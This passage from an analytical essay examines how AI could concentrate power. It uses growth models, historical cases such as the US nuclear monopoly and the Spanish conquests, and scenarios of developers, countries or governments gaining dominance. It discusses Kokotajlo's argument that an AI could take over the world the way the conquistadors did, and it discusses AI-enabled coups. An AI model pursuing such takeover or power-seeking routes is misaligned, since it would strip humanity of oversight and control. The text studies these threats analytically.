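$$g_1 = c\,A_1^{-b_1}A_2^{s_1} \qquad g_2 = c\,A_2^{-b_2}A_1^{s_2}$$

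Here $c$ is a constant that sets the initial speed. The numbers $b_1$ and $b_2$ measure diminishing returns, meaning how much harder each technology becomes to improve as it advances. The numbers $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure spillovers, or how much each technology speeds up when the other one improves. The first technology speeds up if $s_1g_2$ is greater than $b_1g_1$, and the second if $s_2g_1$ is greater than $b_2g_2$. Both can keep speeding up together only if

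$$b_1b_2 < s_1s_2$$

Suppose both values of $b$ are 0.5. Doubling a technology then cuts its own rate of improvement by 29 per cent. If both values of $s$ are 0.6, doubling the other technology raises that rate by 52 per cent, so when both double, progress is about 7 per cent faster. The condition holds, since 0.25 is less than 0.36. If both values of $s$ are only 0.4, the condition fails, since 0.25 is more than 0.16, and progress slows by about 7 per cent each time both double. The next table shows how long each doubling takes if both technologies start out improving by 10 per cent a year.

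| Doubling | Years if s = 0.6 | Years if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Second | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Tenth | 3.6 | 13.4 |

Economists call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising without limit, but it isn't necessarily sudden. The technologies in the first column would become infinitely advanced after 100 years, but for the first decade or two the two columns would look much the same.

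Because the condition multiplies the spillovers, a strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. Values of 1.2 and 0.3 give the same product as two values of 0.6. But if either spillover is zero, the two technologies can't explode together, however strong the other is. For example, better chips might make software research much faster, but there would be no loop if better software didn't help improve chips.

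The full condition in Davidson and colleagues' model covers any number of technologies and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. Automation matters because it closes these loops. Once AI does the research, better software and more chips both add researchers, whereas better software doesn't add any when people do the research.

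Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and automation in other sectors reaches just 5 per cent. In reality something would stop growth before then, so the result is more useful as evidence that weak links can matter than as a forecast for any particular year. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Jones and Restrepo differ on this condition, and the available measurements of research bottlenecks don't settle it.

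### Applying the model to wealth and office

The model describes growth in technology. Applying it to wealth and office is only an analogy, and nobody has estimated how strongly either helps an actor gain more of the other. But the arithmetic suggests a way AI could destabilize a previously stable political system.

Suppose wealth and office each have a $b$ of 0.5 and help each other with an $s$ of 0.4. Their growth slows down, as in the second column of the table. Now add AI capability, with the same diminishing returns and the same links to the other two. Each resource now gets help from two others instead of one. When all three double, their growth rates rise by 23 per cent, although no link has become stronger. Limits on money in politics that worked well enough in a country before AI might therefore stop working.

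Blocking only one link might not be enough. In this example, growth would still accelerate if the law completely separated AI capability from office, because a developer could make money from AI and use it to gain influence. The feedback loops would fade only if the law also separated wealth from office, or weakened every link to below 0.25. Walzer's barriers between spheres would have to block the indirect routes too.

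Politics differs from technology in ways that mostly weaken the loop. An idea isn't used up when someone applies it, but a company that spends $10 million on an election no longer has the money. Nobody can keep doubling the offices they hold, because the number of offices is limited. People may also organise against somebody they see gaining power, so more wealth can sometimes make it harder to win office. New Haven's old families lost their combined hold on wealth and office over a century, although each had presumably helped them keep the other.

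Wealth, office and AI capability also tend to belong to different people. A president, an investor and a developer may all gain from working together, but they must agree on how to divide the gains, and each has to worry that the others will stop needing them. As their resources reinforce one another, power concentrates in this small group. To end up with most of it, one member would have to replace the others or force them to accept a smaller share.

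### When growth widens a lead

Accelerating growth doesn't automatically concentrate power, because rivals may grow just as fast. Whether power concentrates depends on how strongly an actor's growth is affected by what it already has.

Suppose a leader starts with 1.1 units of some resource and a follower with 1. Each gains more at a rate equal to the square of what it holds, so an actor with twice as much gains four times as fast. An actor that starts with $x_0$ has $x_0/(1-x_0t)$ after time $t$.

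| Time | Follower | Leader | Leader's holding divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

The leader started with 10 per cent more than the follower and now has eleven times as much. If these were the only two actors, the leader's share of the total would have risen from 52 to 92 per cent. With ten equal followers, it would have risen from 10 to 52 per cent.

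With exponential growth, an actor with twice as much gains twice as much, so the leader would stay exactly 10 per cent ahead however large both became. With slower growth, the lead would shrink. If each actor gained in proportion to the square root of its holding, for example, the lead would fall to 7 per cent at time 0.9 and to less than 2 per cent at time 10.

Growth can also accelerate without widening a lead very much. In the example with two technologies and an $s$ of 0.6, an actor with twice as much of both gains only 2.14 times as much. A leader that started 10 per cent ahead in both would be 21 per cent ahead after 50 years, when the follower would have grown about a thousandfold. Accelerating AI progress therefore isn't enough to predict that the leader will pull away. The acceleration has to be strong, as it is when gains rise with the square of the holding.

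The lead in the table can also be measured in time. If one unit of time is ten years, the follower starts out growing by 10 per cent a year and always reaches the leader's current level about 11 months later, but the amount the leader gains during those 11 months keeps rising. After eight years the leader has less than twice as much as the follower, and after nine it has 11 times as much. Someone who judged the danger from the first eight years would badly underestimate it.

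MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain why a government might struggle to respond in that last year. Faster technological progress doesn't speed up elections, courts or human thought, so they become slower relative to the technology. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes for a decision that took him hours. A law that takes two years to pass could likewise come after the leader's advantage had grown from less than double to overwhelming.

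The leader in the example would have an infinite amount shortly after the ninth year, so something would have to stop its growth before then. If both actors hit a ceiling at 100 units, the leader reaches it after about nine years and the follower reaches it 11 months later, making them equal again. A huge lead can therefore be temporary. It produces lasting concentration only if the leader uses those months to get something the follower can't get by catching up, such as control of the government.

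### How much rivals can copy

In the example, the follower learned nothing from the leader. In practice, a developer's rivals read its research, hire its staff and study its products, and they can train their own models on its models' outputs. Economists also call these benefits spillovers, but they pass from one actor to another, whereas the spillovers in the growth model pass from one technology to another.

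Suppose each actor's percentage growth depends on how much it has, as in the table, but the follower can use some of the leader's advances. If half of the follower's growth rate depends on the leader's level and half on its own, the leader has twice as much as the follower at time 0.9, rather than 11 times as much. If the follower's growth rate depends entirely on the leader's level, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. To catch up, the follower has to grow faster than the leader, for instance because copying an advance costs less than making it.

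Sharing half the benefit therefore removes most of the leader's extra advantage, but the lead still grows. Open models have so far lagged the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests that spillovers are large. Spillovers could shrink if developers kept their best models for internal research, stopped publishing their methods, and replaced employees with AI systems, which can't leave for a rival.

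MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Wide access would let a rival rent the leader's AI and get some of its benefits, but only while the leader allows it. A rival with its own chips and the knowledge to train a model could carry on after the leader cut it off.

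People who hold office can change how much the leading AI developer's rivals can copy. A government could make developers share some of their methods, or it could ban open models and require a licence that only the largest companies can afford. There may be good reasons for the licence, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. But it would also slow the leading developer's rivals, so that developer has an interest in supporting it whether or not it makes anyone safer.

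## What past leads in a single resource achieved

A leader whose rivals will soon catch up has to use its lead while it lasts. The United States was in this position after August 1945, when it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. No other country had an atomic bomb until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. If a large enough lead in one resource can concentrate power by itself, power should have become concentrated in the United States during those four years.

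### The American nuclear monopoly

As a ratio the American lead was infinite, but the number of bombs was small for most of the period.

| End of year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Even these figures overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one of the early bombs. Until 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry one, all in New Mexico. They couldn't fly from there to Moscow and back, so an attack would have needed airfields in Britain or elsewhere, and the host country's permission to use them.

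In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it didn't expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

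American leaders did try to use their monopoly on the atomic bomb to win concessions from the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to London in September 1945 to negotiate about Eastern Europe and other matters, hoping the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about Byrnes having an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with inspections and no veto for countries caught cheating. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and kept building its bomb. The American monopoly also didn't stop communists from taking full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

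In June 1948, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. For almost a year, cargo planes supplied the city, and in May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade. The bomb may have been why he didn't shoot the planes down, though he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

The shortage of bombs explains a good deal, at least until 1948, but it was partly the government's choice. The government let many of its wartime scientists leave and didn't hurry to expand production, in part because it expected the monopoly to last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. It was wrong by about four years, partly because Soviet spies had obtained the American design.

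A different explanation is that American leaders weren't willing to use the bomb again. Truman told advisers in 1948 that it wasn't a military weapon, because it killed women and children. Bertrand Russell, who had argued ten years earlier that no single form of power was basic, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, but Truman never made that threat. If his reluctance was decisive, we can't learn much from the case about what a more ruthless government could have done with the same lead.

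Soviet conventional forces are the third explanation. American planners credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions, while the United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million within two years of the war's end. Historians have since concluded that many of those divisions existed largely on paper. But Truman had to act on his belief at the time that a nuclear war would begin with the loss of Western Europe.

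One case can't separate these explanations, and they reinforced one another. More bombs might have made up for fewer soldiers, and a government willing to use them would presumably have built more of them. The next few years suggest that having too few bombs wasn't the whole problem. By the end of 1955 the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200, yet it did nothing to stop Soviet tanks from crushing the Hungarian uprising in 1956. By then, however, the Soviet Union could have retaliated against American allies.

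In Hirshleifer's terms, the difference between the two sides seems to have mattered more than the ratio. Having thirteen bombs against none made the United States slightly stronger against a very large country. Bombs are also hard to convert into other kinds of power. They are no use for running a city, and a threat to destroy one is believable only when the stakes are high. In 2013, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that coercive threats by nuclear states had succeeded no more often than those by other states over most of the twentieth century, though some governments may have given way before anyone threatened them, which wouldn't show up in such data. An AI that could earn money, write laws and direct soldiers would be far easier to convert into other kinds of power, so the nuclear monopoly is stronger evidence about single-purpose weapons than about intelligence.

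The United States was also ahead in nearly everything else. It made about half the world's manufactured goods in 1945 and had the largest navy. Its influence in Western Europe owed a lot to roughly $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid. Even with these advantages and the atomic bomb, it led only one of two blocs.

### Cortés and Pizarro

In the Spanish conquests in America, by contrast, a small lead seems to have brought down whole empires. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses these conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined.

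Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor, Atahualpa, that November, and within a year had collected a huge ransom, killed Atahualpa and occupied the capital, Cuzco. Kokotajlo's third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized several of the Indian Ocean's most important ports for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. None of the three had the full strength of his home country behind him.

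Kokotajlo doesn't think the Spaniards' steel, horses and guns are enough to explain their conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spanish did. He suggests they would have lacked skill in strategy and diplomacy. The Spanish knew when they could get away with breaking their word and whom they could turn against the empire, while Atahualpa misjudged what Pizarro was willing to do. Kokotajlo attributes the Spaniards' skill to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

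The historian Matthew Restall gives much more weight to Spain's native allies. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he calls the idea that a few hundred exceptional Spaniards won alone a myth. Kokotajlo's own figures support Restall. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spanish made up roughly 1 per cent of the army. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, which the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for decades, and the Tlaxcalans saw themselves as using the Spanish to destroy the Aztecs.

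Restall also points out that Cortés did little that was new. Capturing a local ruler and governing through him was ordinary Spanish practice by 1519. This makes Cortés less of a genius, but it fits Kokotajlo's explanation rather well, since we would expect experienced conquerors to use practised methods.

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease had weakened the empires the Spanish conquered. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, after a reign of about 80 days. In the Andes, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac several years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons Huáscar and Atahualpa then fought a civil war over the throne. Kokotajlo replies that even if disease cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent, the Spanish were still vastly outnumbered. The reply assumes that power falls in proportion to population.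 If an epidemic kills the emperor and half of his commanders, the surviving soldiers may be unable to act together, and the empire could lose nearly all of its power while most of its people are still alive.

Mexico's native population fell by something like 90 per cent, but over about a century and through several epidemics. In 1521 there were still enough Aztecs to defend their city for almost three months. Smallpox also killed Tlaxcalans, who were allied with Cortés, so it didn't simply shift the balance of numbers in his favour. It did its greatest political damage by killing people who held office.

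The Portuguese had no such help from disease, and Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that disease wasn't essential. But they conquered much less. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian states in this period. The Europeans could hold ports and tax shipping because Asia's great land empires cared little about the sea, and they usually tried not to provoke those empires. They had an advantage in a resource that the strongest actors weren't competing for.

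The conquerors had quite a few failures, although Kokotajlo also argues that they had too few for their successes to be just luck. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of the expedition's overland party reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto died on his expedition through what is now the south-eastern United States, which won Spain nothing. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The expeditions that went badly mostly found no large empire to seize. The Spanish could capture a single ruler who already collected tribute from millions of people and take over a working system of government, but there was nothing comparable to capture where hundreds of separate communities governed themselves.

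In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading several history books, Kokotajlo says his overall opinion hasn't changed. Part of that opinion holds up against the historians' objections. A group with a tiny share of the soldiers, land and wealth ended up ruling two empires, so an actor doesn't need most of the resources at the start if it can direct other people's. But this hardly supports the single-resource thesis. Spanish weapons and skill made such a difference because Mexico and Peru were already divided and tens of thousands of local people had their own reasons to fight.

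The Tlaxcalans, who had allied with Cortés, kept some privileges under Spanish rule, but the Spanish broke many of their promises and took control of the entire region, including their allies' lands. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans only until enough Spaniards had arrived and no rival empire was left for them to join. The conquest of the Incas also continued long after its famous dates. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet emperor, besieged Cuzco with a large army, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

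### Britain's industrial lead

Britain acquired its first large territory in India in much the same way. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. He won because Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, had made a secret deal with him and kept his troops out of the fighting. Britain did not yet have a significant lead in industry, so that lead can't explain the whole of the British Empire.

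The lead developed over the next hundred years. In 1982, the economic historian Paul Bairoch published estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing.

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4% | 20% | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| United States | 1% | 7% | 15% | 24% | 32% |
| Germany | 4% | 5% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| China | 33% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| India | 20% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

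The early figures for China and India are rough, because nobody at the time counted what village weavers produced. Britain's share peaked at less than a quarter, but the country had only about 2 per cent of the world's people. Its lead was much larger in the newest industries, and around 1860 it made about half of the world's iron.

Britain could turn this lead into power over countries that hadn't industrialised. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, the iron steamship *Nemesis* could sail up Chinese rivers against wind and current while towing sailing warships. China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 of its own. But about two-thirds of that army was Egyptian or Sudanese, and its commander,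 Herbert Kitchener, first had to build a railway across the desert to supply it. By 1913 nearly a quarter of the world's people lived under British rule.

The same naval lead achieved much less in Europe. In 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, hinted that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight Britain as well. Prussia and Austria attacked the next year. Britain had the world's largest navy but a small army, and France wouldn't help, so Britain stayed out of the war and Denmark lost the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. Ships couldn't replace soldiers in a war on land, and Parliament had never wanted to pay for a large army in peacetime.

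Britain therefore gained much more power over countries without modern industry than over the other industrial countries. The earlier two-resource formula gives this pattern when the elasticity is low.

Britain's rivals caught up partly by copying its technology. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but these laws worked poorly. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed for America in 1789, and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island. After Britain dropped the restrictions, its manufacturers sold machines to anyone who could pay, and its investors financed many of the railways that carried American grain and steel. A leader usually has to sell some of its advantage to its rivals in order to profit from it.

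Germany gained more than Britain did from a British invention. In the late 1870s two cousins, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, found a way to make good steel from iron ore that contains phosphorus. Germany had recently taken a region rich in this ore from France. By 1893 Germany was making more steel than Britain, and the United States had overtaken both. Germany and the United States also had larger populations than Britain, and they used tariffs to keep British goods out while their own factories grew.

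Countries without industry could sometimes catch up too. In 1853 Japan could not counter the American steamships sent to demand access to its ports. By 1905 it had defeated Russia, using battleships built in Britain. China faced similar pressure over the same half-century but didn't catch up. Both countries could buy the technology, so the difference probably lay in how their governments responded.

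Britain had several decades to use its lead, compared with four years for the United States and its bomb, but it still didn't pull steadily further ahead. Its economy grew by only about 2 per cent a year, and its lead in iron or cotton didn't make it grow faster than countries that were catching up. This may be the least reliable part of the comparison with AI, because a developer could use its product to do research, and a mill owner couldn't use cloth that way.

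### What the statistics can tell

Famous cases are easy to choose to suit an argument, so political scientists have also studied hundreds of disputes at once. They usually measure a country's strength with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages the country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. To compare two countries, researchers divide one country's score by the sum of both. This capability ratio has the same form as Tullock's contest formula with a decisiveness of 1.

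*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcome of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

Part of the problem may be that the index averages its components. Suppose one country has 10 per cent of the world's people, city-dwellers and soldiers, but only 2 per cent of its steel, energy and military spending, and another has the reverse. Both score 6 per cent, so the capability ratio predicts an even contest, although one has a large, poorly equipped army and the other a small, modern one. An average treats every resource as a perfect substitute for every other, so no resource can be a bottleneck.

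Carroll and Kenkel kept the same data but used machine learning to combine the six components. They trained several kinds of model to predict which side would win a dispute or whether it would end in stalemate, and gave more weight to the models that did better on disputes they hadn't been trained on. The resulting score, called Dispute Outcome Expectations, predicts outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio.

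A tenfold improvement may still be small if the starting point was very low. If the old ratio removed 1 per cent of the error in a simple guess, for example, the new score would remove about 10 per cent. But the improvement came from the same six numbers, so the way a country's resources combine evidently carries information that the average loses. This fits the several-sources thesis but doesn't prove it. The models could also have done better because some components matter more than others, even if none is a bottleneck.

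Strength can matter even if it predicts the outcomes of disputes poorly. Weak countries usually give way before a quarrel becomes a militarised dispute, so those cases never enter the data. The weak countries that do appear may have a powerful ally or care more about the outcome. The data can therefore understate the advantage of being strong.

The new score also changed some earlier findings. Carroll and Kenkel used it to repeat a 2008 study of when states come into conflict. Contrary to that study, they found conflict most likely when the state that benefits less from the existing order is far more powerful than the other. This may apply to a sudden lead in AI, which could give an actor far more power than its territory, office or legal rights reflect. Such an actor would have the most to gain from demanding a new arrangement.

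In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley criticises measures such as population and GDP because they count a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend on itself. A country with 100 units of resources that needs 90 to feed, police and defend its people has 10 left to use against others. A country with 40 units that needs only 10 has 30 left.

Nobody publishes national accounts of this kind, so Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as an approximation. In 1870, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China's economy was almost twice as large as Britain's, but Britain's income per person was about six times as high. By Beckley's measure, Britain was therefore about three times as powerful, which fits the history of the period much better than GDP does. Beckley applies the same reasoning to China today and concludes that gross figures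 hide its weaknesses. The multiplication is only a rule of thumb, however. It gives size and efficiency equal weight, which the idea of subtracting costs doesn't require.

Net resources could matter even more with AI. Human workers consume much of what they produce, and a state also has to educate, police and look after them. AI workers need chips, electricity and maintenance, but an owner who ran them cheaply might have a larger surplus than a much bigger economy of human workers. The owner's share of world GDP would understate its power. But a developer whose chips wear out in a few years, and who spends all of its revenue replacing them, would have no surplus, however large that revenue was.

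This evidence can't show what would happen with a larger lead than any observed. Suppose the largest observed leads were ten to one, and the stronger side won 91 per cent of those contests. If the chance of winning keeps following Tullock's formula, it rises to 99.9 per cent at a thousand to one. But if the other 9 per cent of contests are decided by things that strength can't overcome, such as terrain or the will to resist, the chance stays at 91 per cent however large the lead. Both possibilities fit data that stop at ten to one.

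Between 1800 and 1998, according to the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, the weaker side won nearly three in ten wars between very unequal opponents. But the stronger side usually had other commitments and rivals, and could withdraw if the war became too expensive. An actor stronger than all of its rivals together might not have to hold anything back, but there has never been one. The United States came closest in 1945, with about 38 per cent of the capability index, which doesn't count atomic bombs.

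## How AI-enabled concentration of power would unfold

Nobody knows from experience how AI might make one actor stronger than all its rivals combined. But the order in which an actor gains its resources affects who could stop it and what outsiders would notice first. A developer could pull ahead in AI and then acquire the other resources. AI could become cheap, so that the owners of chips, energy and capital gain most. A government could take over AI that a company built. Or a small group could gain moderate advantages in one field after another, without clearly taking control.

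### One developer pulls ahead

An intelligence explosion would start inside a company, which could use each new model to develop the next before anyone outside had seen it. Once no rival had a comparable model, the company would sell AI services, use the income to buy most of the world's AI chips, and then acquire robots, factories and political influence.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) strengthened the evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

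Employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That is three times the figure Cunningham and colleagues used when they concluded that AI progress didn't yet sustain itself. The higher figure doesn't by itself show that progress now sustains itself, because the new model is presumably also more capable, and their calculation depends on the productivity gain per point of capability. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, as METR had pointed out.

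*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives further reasons for caution. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The latter finding counts against the view that a shortage of chips or human reviewers will soon hold research back. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

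METR mainly compared Anthropic with its own past, which is weak evidence about Anthropic's lead over rivals. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the same month. If all the leading developers speed up equally, the gaps between them stay the same in months, but each month represents more progress.

The first visible sign would be a growing gap between the models a developer sells and the ones it uses itself. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration in AI R&D becomes clear only when one counts such models. A more worrying sign would be a developer that stopped selling access to its best model at any price because it earned more by using the model itself.

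The developer would also need to keep its lead while it acquired other resources. Rivals might copy its advances, chipmakers might refuse to depend on a single customer, or a government might intervene. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so many of the actions they would need to take to seize power would be illegal or at least suspicious.

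### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leading country could gain dominant power without attacking anyone or breaking any laws if its economy grew larger than all the others combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether AI could make this possible. It assumes that once machines do all the work, each economy's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The table applies the essay's formula to a leading country and the rest of the world, with no copying or trade between them.

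| Leader's share of world output at the start | After its economy grows tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 93% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The United States has about 25 per cent of world output. If it went alone and everyone else traded freely, the others would form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Forethought thinks the United States could reach it alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now one to three. An eightfold rise would make it eight to three, or about 73 per cent of world output, close to Forethought's figure of about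 70.

The comparison with Britain is weaker than it looks. Britain's share of the world economy peaked at about 9 per cent by Maddison's estimates, so an eightfold rise must have started from little more than 1 per cent. Even at that peak, most of the world economy belonged to others, which would not be true after a rise from 25 to 73 per cent.

Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. In Forethought's example, everyone's output falls to a third of its earlier level. The leader recovers in about 19 months if output doubles every year, or in about seven weeks if it doubles every month. It also keeps its lead, because everyone loses the same share. But if the leader starts with 60 per cent of total output, and its output falls to a third while everyone else's only halves, both sides end up producing 20 per cent of the original total and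 the leader loses its advantage. A country that depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories could lose a larger share of its output than its rivals.

Of the objections, Forethought finds the one about copying most convincing. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American developers would compete to sell AI's work to foreign firms. An American AI might show workers in Germany how to build new robots, but the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban its own companies from making very profitable sales, and those companies might lose the customers to Chinese developers. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. An alliance might make that effort against authoritarian states by extending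 today's export controls on chips. A group that had seized power in one country might also make such an effort.

A commenter in the online discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to become much easier to keep once AI does all the research, because a foreign state would have nobody to recruit as a spy. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the rest of the world unless other countries attacked it or imposed a strict embargo. These are large exceptions, because foreign armies and suppliers could still stop it.

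Members of an alliance might also worry that they would be excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

The leader could make its lead permanent by taking something the others couldn't copy, such as the energy and materials of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the Sun's energy, it would keep its share even after everyone had the same technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim nearly all of that energy.

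A single company would find all this harder. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Forethought supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. If it doubled once a year, as Forethought originally expected soon after artificial general intelligence, the company would need almost nine years. Forethought later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because an intelligence explosion would come first and produce better technology. Even the first trillion would be hard to raise. Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, the largest ever, raised $81 billion.

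### AI becomes cheap and its suppliers grow rich

If several developers keep offering similar models, AI will become cheap and people will use much more of it. The owners of whatever is scarcest, such as chips, memory or sites with enough electricity, then collect the rents. They reinvest in more of these resources while machines take over people's work. Eventually governments depend on these owners for most of their tax revenue, and the owners gain political influence without having the best AI.

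Rents from a scarce input last only while few people own it and nobody can replace it. The bottleneck might also keep moving. If chips are scarce for two years, then memory, then electricity, each group of owners gains for a while, but none accumulates enough to control the others unless the same investors own all three.

The early signs would appear in company accounts, as developers' profit margins shrank and their suppliers' grew. Developers might also have to give suppliers shares in exchange for computing. In late 2026 investors were betting that this would not happen, at least to the leading developers. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's stock market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Investors would probably not pay that much for the company if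 they expected its product to become nearly free.

Amodei thinks it plausible that AI companies, chipmakers and the businesses that use AI could together earn about $3 trillion a year and be worth $30 trillion, with personal fortunes in the trillions. He compares these fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which was about 2 per cent of US GDP. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion in January 2026. Rockefeller's fortune didn't stop the Supreme Court from breaking up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911, but his shares in the separate companies rose in value, making him richer.

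Amodei fears that ordinary people would have less leverage than they had in 1911, because the economy would no longer need their work. Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, applies the same argument to governments. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated, but it loses that reason if a few companies pay nearly all the tax. Some oil-rich states have ignored their citizens' interests in this way. Norway hasn't, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so it matters what institutions a country has before the money arrives.

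### A government takes over AI it did not build

A government already has political office, courts and armed force, and lacks only the best AI. A foreign rival's progress or a serious cyberattack could give it a reason to seek control over that AI. It might first demand to test new models, then require its approval before a company releases them, and finally decide who may use them. If it then used AI to replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse its orders, this could be an AI-enabled coup.

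Amodei ranks the actors he worries about most. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Next come democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres on their territory, and then AI companies. Putting China first and companies last is convenient for an American developer, but his point about data centres holds regardless of the order. A government with no AI industry could seize a foreign company's data centre and use the models there.

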